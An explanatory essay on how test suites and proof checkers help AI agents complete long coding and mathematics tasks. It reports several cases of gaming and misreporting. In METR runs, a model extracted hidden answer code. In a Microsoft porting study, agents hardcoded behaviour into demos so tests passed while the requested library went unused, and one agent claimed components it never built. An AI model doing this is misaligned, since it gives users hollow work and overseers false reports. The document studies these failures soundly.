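| JustHTML | Public html5lib tests | Roughly 9,200 tests of parsing | Stenström directed the agents | Working HTML parser | Tests do not measure speed |
| Game reconstruction | The original game | All behaviour, if the bytes match | Hobbyists direct the agents | Reconstructed source code | Original names and comments usually lost |
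| Cursor's browser | Public web standards and tests; other browsers | Partial, and weak for appearance | Cursor's staff set the goal and ran the agents | Displays readable pages | Did not compile at first; layout errors |
| TinyMonOS | The agent's own tests; self-compilation | Strong for the compiler, weak for graphics | Monperrus set goals and wrote no code | Small working system and game | 113 faults found and fixed during the work |

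### How many attempts failed?

We can't infer from published successes how often similar attempts fail. Anthropic says that its individual developers migrated ten code packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. The method is reliable if those ten came from eleven attempts, but it usually fails if they came from fifty. Developers can also easily abandon a failed attempt without reporting it. Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether a port of Bun was possible, and at first he did not expect it to work. If it had failed, he might never have written about it. Anthropic and GitHub also sell the agents that did the work, so both have a reason to publicise the successes.

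Microsoft's .NET team has published a record that includes failures. Over ten months, Copilot's coding agent opened 878 pull requests in the main .NET repository, and the team merged 535 (61%), according to a summary by daily.dev. The team gives a success rate of 67.9%, presumably because it leaves out requests that were still open. The agent succeeded on 84.7% of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5% of performance tasks. Better setup instructions raised its success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so some of the failures came from how people had prepared the work. These pull requests were individual changes to an existing program, and the success rate for a complete port could be much higher or lower.

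Developers also choose which projects to attempt. Kling started with the JavaScript engine partly because test262 covers it well, and Sumner planned his port around a test suite he could reuse unchanged. If people mostly attempt large ports where good tests exist, nearly every published success will have had an oracle, even if agents could sometimes manage without one. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give agents the same task with and without the oracle.

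## Can agents do long work that has no earlier solution, if a checker exists?

Agents can do such work in mathematics. During 2026, they settled famous open problems, and computers checked many of the proofs. The agents that ported Bun had both an old program to copy and tests to run, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. An open mathematical problem separates the two, because it has no solution to copy and a proof checker can still verify a new one. Such problems also require new ideas, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt treats as a separate difficulty from checking.

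### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The statement and the proof are separate pieces of code. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof could have three steps:

1. Write the two numbers as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers.
2. Propose k + m as half of their sum.
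3. Cite the distributive law, which gives 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

Lean's core program, the kernel, substitutes 2, k and m into the distributive law and compares the result with the required equation. If the author had proposed k × m as half of the sum, the two would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks every such step, and a long proof can contain millions of them.

The kernel cannot detect when a statement differs from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by a Lean expert, gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement.

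A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. The misleading version in effect required only that p + q − n equal 0, and Lean returns 0 whenever it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. For n = 20, the primes 3 and 3 qualify because 6 − 20 evaluates to 0. The same pair works for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof.

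Some Lean statements are easy for a person to check. In October 2026, OpenAI published a model's proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. By contrast, the company Axiom's Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The post presents Axiom's proof as the best evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

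Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Sutherland (2026) published checks of the proof the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because Lean lets an author declare new axioms, so a proof could assume its own conclusion. Two independently written kernels also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean's own kernel. The comparison mode of one of these kernels confirmed that the theorems matched a separate copy of the statements, but a person still has to read that copy.

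### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, t is time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity or blowup.

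Blowup is easy to get if the force f doesn't have to be smooth. A mathematician can choose almost any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the f that would produce it. Finding a flow for which f stays smooth is hard, because several terms must grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes such a flow, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin while its total energy stays finite.

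OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September 2026, using an internal model that was still in training. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. The researchers gave different versions to different groups of agents, so they did not tell the agents which answer was right. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and prompted the groups with those ideas. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of C, which also settles D.

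The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models write). Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The agents had no solution to copy, but they had an earlier method to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their combined flow needed a force that was not smooth, so it did not meet the prize's conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work. So did a proof by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who used AI to solve a version of the Euler problem and announced their result 12 hours before OpenAI's.

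Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to his work with Alpöge, since the two had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone saw the work, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even if the agents did benefit, they could not have copied the whole answer, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had only a proof for Euler and an unverified one for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

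### Did the agents use the checker while they searched?

For Navier–Stokes, Lean seems to have been used only at the end. OpenAI describes a separate stage in which another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the finished proof into Lean and verifying it. OpenAI also says that the search agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Since they could run code, they could in principle have used Lean during the search too.

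Other results also began with a written proof, followed by a Lean version. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. Lean therefore served mainly as a grading oracle for the search. During translation, it was probably an in-loop oracle, since a model can compile each part and correct the errors, with the written proof as a guide.

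A reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes an Anthropic effort in which agents used Lean throughout, building a proof piece by piece. At first they could not keep track of the work, but they succeeded after switching to a tool that recorded which intermediate goals they had proved and which were still open. A comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a checker can help organise a long proof as well as verify it.

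Agents without Lean can still check an argument by reading it, testing special cases or running calculations. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones, so one agent can look for gaps in another's work even when no program verifies the whole proof.

### Yang–Mills: when the theorem itself is in doubt

In 1954, the physicists Yang and Mills proposed a type of theory that was later used to describe the forces between elementary particles. Physicists routinely calculate with such theories, but nobody had proved that a quantum version is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for that proof and for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter.

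In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to help turn them into scientific understanding. A committee of five, chaired by David Gross, took on this work for Yang–Mills. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say they first checked whether the Lean code used the standard definitions and whether it agreed with the written proof.

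They reported on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. For example, theories in which particles never interact can meet the general requirements for a quantum field theory, so proving that some theory meets them would not prove that Yang–Mills theory exists. A correct proof of the weaker theorem would still pass every kernel. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

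Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. No proof checker can detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. The committee took about a month to reach its findings, whereas translating and checking the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours. Its members were criticised for withholding the proof in the meantime, then released OpenAI's remaining material before assessing it. They still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that readers get a proof together with an account of what it establishes.

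The theorem statement was easier to settle for Navier–Stokes because the Clay Institute had published exact versions of the problem, though someone still had to compare the Lean version with the official one. For Yang–Mills, experts had to decide what the theorem should say before a computer check could be useful.

### How often do such attempts succeed?

Two famous proofs could be rare successes among many failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids part of this problem by starting from a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, AI did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check.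 They made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it said it had given to an internal model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so most did not need thousands of agents or the kind of steering OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes groups.

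Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The agent had presumably stopped work on the others without one, which is further evidence that it did not need a Lean check to find a proof. But the lack of a check let errors through. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof. Another 14 needed repairs. Lean code may also cover less than the paper does. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

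A checker can confirm a proof, but the agent still has to find the idea for it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs the same 68 open problems, a budget of $300 for each and no human guidance. Every answer had to be a Lean proof, so the checker was excellent. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty. The internal model behind OpenAI's October release was also stronger than any model the public could use.

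### Programs that improve on the known best

An agent can also work towards a score when nobody knows the best possible answer. TIS-100 is a puzzle game in which players write programs for a machine made of twelve tiny processors. The game counts the cycles (time steps) a program takes, the processors it uses and the instructions it contains. Lower is better for all three, and players have competed on a public leaderboard for a decade.

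Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual but withheld the leaderboard. A program counted as a new frontier point if no player's program tied or beat it on all three scores: cycles, processors and instructions. Suppose the players' best programs use 80 cycles, 6 processors and 40 instructions, or 120 cycles, 4 processors and 25 instructions. A program with 100 cycles, 5 processors and 30 instructions would be new, because the first program needs more processors and the second needs more cycles.

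The models found 133 such points on 18 of the 55 puzzles, including three outright records for speed. Each program also had to pass 100,000 tests, which guards against programs that work only on the game's own inputs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each found new points on 11 puzzles, while five models found none. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 53 puzzles but improved on the players' programs on only one, so a model can be good at finding working programs without often improving on existing ones.

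The models may have learned some of the players' tricks in training, but they could not have copied a program that beat every entry on the leaderboard. Within days, players improved on most of the models' programs. The study shows that agents can outperform existing programs when they have a score to guide them, but it provides little evidence about long tasks because the models had only 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle.

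### Work with neither a reference nor a checker

Agents can do difficult new work without a reference implementation to match, and apparently without consulting a formal checker as they go. The Navier–Stokes agents had an earlier method but no earlier solution, and most of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof.

But mathematics has an exact standard of correctness even when no computer applies it. A model can learn that standard in training, from exercises with checkable answers, and agents can use it to criticise each other's arguments. The mathematical results do not show how well agents would perform on tasks where experts disagree about what a good answer is, or learn only years later whether an answer was right.

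In these projects, people did most of the work that had no checker. OpenAI's researchers decided which problems to attempt, and Gross's committee decided what would count as Yang–Mills theory and who deserved credit. The quality of the explanation also had no checker. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", although the pair soon had a version that passed Lean.

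## Why would an oracle matter more as tasks get longer?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result, so being able to find and repair mistakes matters more than it does on a short task. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step.

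### A simple model of errors and repairs

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and it catches and repairs a share d of its errors. If errors are independent and one unrepaired error ruins the task, then

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − d))^n

With 500 steps and an error rate of 1%, an agent that catches none of its errors succeeds about 0.7% of the time. An agent that catches 90% of them succeeds 61% of the time, and one that catches 99% succeeds 95% of the time. At the same error rate, the benefit changes with the length of the task:

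| Steps | Agent catches no errors | Agent catches 90% | Agent catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | Practically 0% | 0.7% | 61% |

On a 5-step task, even an excellent oracle adds only about 5 percentage points. On a 500-step task, it adds about 94. We can also solve the formula for the length at which the agent has an even chance of success:

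n₅₀ ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − d))

At a 1% error rate, this horizon is 69 steps with no repairs, 693 if the agent catches 90% of its errors and about 6,930 if it catches 99%. Increases in d matter most near 100%, since going from 98% to 99% doubles the horizon, while going from 0% to 1% hardly changes it. That is a reason to want a nearly perfect verifier, as Carlini did for the C compiler.

### Where the model fails

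In the model, all tasks of the same length are equally hard, but real failures cluster. For example, METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every run had an independent, even chance of success, the agent would succeed in all six on only one task in 64. Its errors must therefore be correlated, for example because it misunderstands the same requirement on every attempt.

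An oracle is less valuable than the simple formula suggests when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but the agent errs at 0.1% of steps on nine tasks out of ten and at 9.1% of steps on the tenth. Without repairs, it completes 55% of 500-step tasks, compared with 0.7% when errors are spread evenly. Catching 90% of errors raises the 55% to 86%, a large gain but much smaller than with evenly spread errors. Agents also catch some errors without a test. The agent that wrote TinyMonOS found 17 of its compiler's 57 known faults by reading the code.

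Repairs can also add faults. Suppose one repair in ten introduces a new fault, and the agent catches 99% of its original errors. If it never checks its repairs, its success rate on a 500-step task falls from 95% to 58%. Testing each repair keeps the rate at about 95%, because the tests catch the new faults. This is practical only if the oracle is quick and inexpensive to run.

Errors that the oracle cannot detect stay in the program however long the agent works. Suppose a fifth of all errors affect only speed, and the tests compare only output. Then d cannot exceed 80%. Even if the agent repairs everything the tests reveal, a 500-step program will pass its tests every time but be free of errors only 37% of the time. A 5,000-step program will almost never be free of errors. The C compiler had this kind of problem, because its agents could keep fixing wrong outputs but its tests did not reveal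 slow code.

### Greenblatt's account

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that agents had become far better at easy-and-cheap-to-verify software engineering (SWE) tasks than at other long tasks. An agent can check its results on these tasks quickly, reliably and at low cost, so it can write a test suite or benchmark and then spend a very long time improving its program against it. Bad decisions usually do little lasting harm, because the tests expose them and the agent tries again. Greenblatt says this works best when small fixes add up to a finished program and a good test suite is not hard to write and is easy to run.

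Greenblatt puts easy-and-cheap-to-verify tasks that need few new ideas in a separate category, where "new" means not already on the internet. An agent that needs a clever idea can rely less on fixing one failure after another. He also thinks that programs with many parts running at once, or with complex algorithms at their centre, are harder to build in small steps.

Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon for checkable tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's task suite, and thought a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about four times. In the simple model, an agent would get a 20-fold gap if it caught 97.5% of its errors on one kind of task and 50% on the other. But Greenblatt's figure is a judgement based on several demonstrations, and the two sets of tasks differ in more than how easily an agent can check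 its work. For example, he says the METR tasks that agents still failed were not typical software engineering. He thinks better scaffolds would help somewhat on METR's suite but would not close most of the gap.

### Practice in training and checking at work

Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps twice. A developer can train a model on tasks that a program can score, and the finished agent can keep checking and correcting its work. He ranks tasks in three levels, from the easiest for agents to the hardest:

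1. Tasks the agent can easily check for itself, such as porting a program that has a good test suite.
2. Tasks the developer can check during training but the agent cannot easily check while it works. An example is writing a date parser from a description when only the evaluator has the old parser.
3. Tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as choosing a research direction.

Greenblatt has the impression that the drop from level 1 to level 2 is much larger than the drop from level 2 to level 3, but he gives no measurements. If he is right, having an oracle to test against during the task matters more than practice in training, because developers can train models on both of the first two levels.

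The best-known statement of the training argument is a 2025 post by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how easily someone can check the result. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
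- The result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

A sudoku puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance. Carlini's work on the compiler project was mostly this kind of preparation. Karpathy similarly argues that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI can learn, because it determines how much a model can practise.

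"Verifier's law" is a rule of thumb, since Wei gives no unit for measuring verifiability. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, but he sets no general deadline, so an unsolved problem cannot refute the prediction. His main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify. This is consistent with the law, but it is weak evidence that progress would have been slower on tasks that are hard to verify.

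### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt also ran agents on his own tasks, using a scaffold he had written. Two of these were software projects that he thought would take one person between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code. Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing instructions, some of which he reused for other tasks, and had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code.

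These results show that agents can make a lot of progress without much help, but not that they can finish such projects. Even on the most favourable figures, the agents did a year's work on a three-year project. A time horizon counts only completed tasks, so the trials are weak evidence for any particular horizon. Greenblatt has not named the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates.

One AI research task, whose results were also easy to verify with few resources, required agents to improve something that people had already optimised well. The agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Being able to check their work was not enough on its own. The comparison with the software projects is imperfect, however,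 because the agents also lost a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

### How the estimates compare with METR's measurements

METR's horizons grew quickly during 2026, but they also became harder to measure.

| Model | Reported in | 50% time horizon | Main uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | METR (2026) |
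| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours | 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Treatment of cheating | Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one work week | Updated suite with longer tasks | Faisal |

The older suite had too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. In June, the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR (2026) had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and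 over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error could not produce a 20-fold gap by itself. Large gaps between kinds of work are also common. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered work as different as self-driving and operating a computer, and METR now expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

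Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on checkable tasks that need few new ideas. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12 hours by 20 gives 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, which is at the low end of his range.

Greenblatt forecast a horizon of years to decades for the end of 2026. Multiplying METR's November figure of about 40 hours by 20 gives 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Reaching even two years, or about 4,000 hours, would take a 100-fold gap. Greenblatt did expect progress on these tasks to accelerate, because an agent that could recover from all its mistakes would have no limit on its horizon. In the simple model, raising d from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and the next doubling needs only another 2.5 points. These gains stop once the remaining errors are ones the oracle cannot detect.

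METR's figure does not isolate the tasks Greenblatt had in mind, so it cannot show whether the forecast was right. The updated suite also includes more open-ended work, so his 20-fold ratio may no longer apply. The Bun and Copilot ports are closer to what he meant, but they cannot show a 50% success rate without a count of failed attempts.

Greenblatt forecast a 90% horizon of only hours or days, at least a hundred times shorter than his 50% horizon. If tasks were equally hard, the simple model would make it only about 6.6 times shorter. Greenblatt explains that the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks, so an agent might complete half of a set of year-long projects and still fail some tasks that take a day.

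The November results are consistent with Greenblatt's view that agents are weaker where checking requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Greenblatt had found poor judgement the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small safety-research projects.

There is less agreement about ordinary work inside AI companies. Greenblatt thought that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at 33 times for OpenAI's data and 41 times for Google's. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, while Greenblatt's post is mainly about 50%. Naam also estimates the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability. One objection Naam discusses is that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more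 than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% overall. Even so, the data are a reason not to apply METR's horizons, or Greenblatt's longer ones, to everyday research.

### Other explanations for the gap

Agents might do well on large checkable tasks for reasons other than catching their errors. Each explanation leads us to expect something different when the task or the tests change:

| Explanation | If the agent loses its tests | If the tests stay but the task changes |
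|---|---|---|
| The agent catches its errors | Success falls, and falls most on long tasks | Success falls if the new errors are ones the tests miss |
| The model practised on similar tasks | Little change | Success falls on kinds of task that developers could not score |
| The model remembers public code | Little change for well-known programs | Success falls on private or newly invented programs |
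| The task needs few new ideas | Little change | Success falls if the task needs an unpublished idea |
| The task splits into small parts | Some fall, because failing tests also identify the parts | Success falls if the parts depend heavily on each other |

Memorisation may partly explain the C compiler, since Claude had probably seen GCC's code in training. It explains less about the Bun port, where the agents had the original source code. Greenblatt says that for some of the large tasks he knew of, the internet held no results a model could have memorised, but he does not identify those tasks. Benchmarks that screen for memorised programs can test this explanation better than individual projects.

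The need for new ideas also matters. It would explain why Greenblatt's agents achieved months of work on software but only days on the AI research task, and why GPT-6 Astra solved so few of the *FrontierMath Erdős* problems despite having a perfect checker. But we can't infer from the Erdős result how much a checker helps when the necessary ideas are already available.

The most serious challenge to Greenblatt's interpretation came from a reader who replied to his post and proposed measuring a task's length by how long each person would need to work on it if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. Someone new to a port can pick a failing test, look up what the old program does, write the missing code and run the tests to check that nothing else broke. The next person can then do the same. By this measure, a project that would take one person a year might be only a few days or a week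 long. The reader expected such a team to make many mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and to write code that was hard to maintain, and thought AI reimplementations were failing in roughly this way.

If the reader is right, we should not expect agents to do as well on a checkable task that is hard to divide. METR's definition is consistent with this, since it does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one long task. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that he was assuming AI costs of roughly 1% to 100% of what people would charge, not unlimited labour. He added that agents may become especially good at working in small pieces, because they can read notes and pick up the state of a project quickly. If so, an agent that can handle only a week's work at a time could still speed up AI research considerably.

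The C compiler project supports the reader's point. The agents could see from the start whether the Linux kernel booted, but they made progress only after Carlini's harness split the kernel into separate problems. The harness also showed which files the new compiler had mistranslated, so we can't tell from this case how much of the improvement came from dividing the work and how much from better checking.

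## What happens when the same task is run with and without an oracle?

In five experiments, agents attempted the same tasks with and without a supplied oracle. They scored higher on average with the oracle, with gains ranging from 1 to 50 percentage points. But in the experiment with the closest inspection of the finished code, agents that ran the tests often neglected part of the job that the tests did not cover.

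### Porting a table at Microsoft

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two agents port a data table from React to Angular, two frameworks for building web pages. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original, part of Microsoft's Fluent UI collection, has about 5,800 lines of code. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 (the Claude agent) and the other with GPT-5.5 (the GPT agent).

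The researchers wanted a library, meaning a set of components that other programmers can use in their own applications. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks, "not as monolithic demos". In every run the agent had the original program and its source code, which defined the correct behaviour. The researchers varied its access to 222 tests, which operate the table in a web browser and check what happens:

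- **No tests.** The instructions told the agent to check its work against the original and to stop when it believed the port was complete.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests as often as it liked, but the instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests with looser instructions.** The researchers removed the warning and some of the guidance on how to work. They told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

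An agent with access could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The original passes all 222 tests, so a faithful port would too. Each agent did the task three times under each condition, for 18 runs in total.

| Agent | No tests | Tests with a warning | Tests with looser instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |

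Without the tests, the agents reproduced 76% of the tested behaviour on average. With them, they scored 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 runs, at least 32 points above the best score without tests.

In the twelfth run, the GPT agent had the tests but never ran them. It opened the help text for the test tool once, wrote a library, reviewed it and finished in about nine minutes. Its score of 161 is within the range the GPT agent got without tests. This suggests the tests raised scores only when an agent used them, though a single hurried run is weak evidence.

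The provided tests also kept the agents working longer. The Claude agent spent 17 to 27 minutes on the task without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and it ran them between 35 and 114 times. No run reached a time limit, so the agents without the provided tests stopped because they thought they had finished. They had written their own tests, but these did not click or drag anything in a browser. In one run the Claude agent considered a browser test but decided that its existing tests were enough, and its library failed 33 of the 222 provided tests. The experiment can't separate the effect of the information in a failed test from the effect of the extra work it prompts, because no agent without the provided tests was made to keep working for three hours.

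### Did the library do the work?

A test can click on a table only if some application displays it. To run the tests, an agent therefore had to build a demo, a small application that uses the library. When a user drags the edge of a column, the demo should pass the movement to the library, which calculates the new width. But an agent could instead write that calculation directly into the demo. The tests would still pass, but a programmer who installed the library might find that its columns did not resize.

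Ma and colleagues checked where the code was for four features: row selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests, the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature. Across those 12 runs, the demo bypassed the library for 20 of the 48 features. The library had its own version of 12 of these, which the demo never used, and no working version of the other 8. The GPT agent bypassed its library in all five runs in which it used the tests. The Claude agent did so in two of six, both with the looser instructions.

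One GPT run, which scored 221, produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In its final message, the agent still listed standalone table components among the things it had built.

To confirm these findings, the researchers replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing (a no-op ablation) and reran that feature's tests. In one run from each agent, the demo had passed all 29 resizing tests. With the library's resizing code disabled, the Claude agent's demo passed only 17, so it had been using the library. The GPT agent's demo still passed all 29, so its library had contributed nothing. The researchers repeated this for all 12 features whose library version seemed unused, and no score changed.

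In all three runs without the tests, the Claude agent included the file needed to publish the library as a package and at least ten files of its own tests. In its six runs with access to the tests, it included neither, even when its demo used the library.

Ma and colleagues call this pattern "building to the test". The agent delivers what a valid test checks but leaves out other parts of the request. Carlini's C compiler, which produces slow code, is a similar case.

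### Is building to the test a kind of reward hacking?

Ma and colleagues distinguish the two because the agents could not read the test answers, a correct port would pass, and the demos did what the tests checked. By contrast, a date parser that only stores the test answers cannot parse dates.

Whether the distinction holds depends on what the evaluator meant the score to measure. The agents earned their scores if the aim was to measure how the table behaves. But if the score was meant to show that the library was finished, they scored well without doing the work, which fits the usual definition of reward hacking. The researchers come close to this second view when they describe copying a tested feature into the demo as "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy".

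It is hard to tell whether the agents left the gap deliberately. In one run the GPT agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it did. Ma and colleagues also consider that the agents may not have noticed the gap, since their final messages described the libraries as complete. That is weak evidence, because an agent that had noticed could have written the same message.

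The distinction is still useful because the two problems have different remedies. Held-out tests would expose an agent that had stored the answers, but more tests of sorting and resizing would not have exposed an unused library. Finding that problem requires a check of the missing requirement, such as the script Ma and colleagues wrote to see whether the demo calls the library. They did not let the agents run that script, so we don't know whether the agents would have fixed their libraries or left out something else.

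### How far the Microsoft results go

The experiment covered one task, with three runs per agent under each condition. That is enough to show a large effect on scores, but not to estimate how often agents build to the test. Even if the 12 runs were a random sample, a result of 7 in 12 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 81%.

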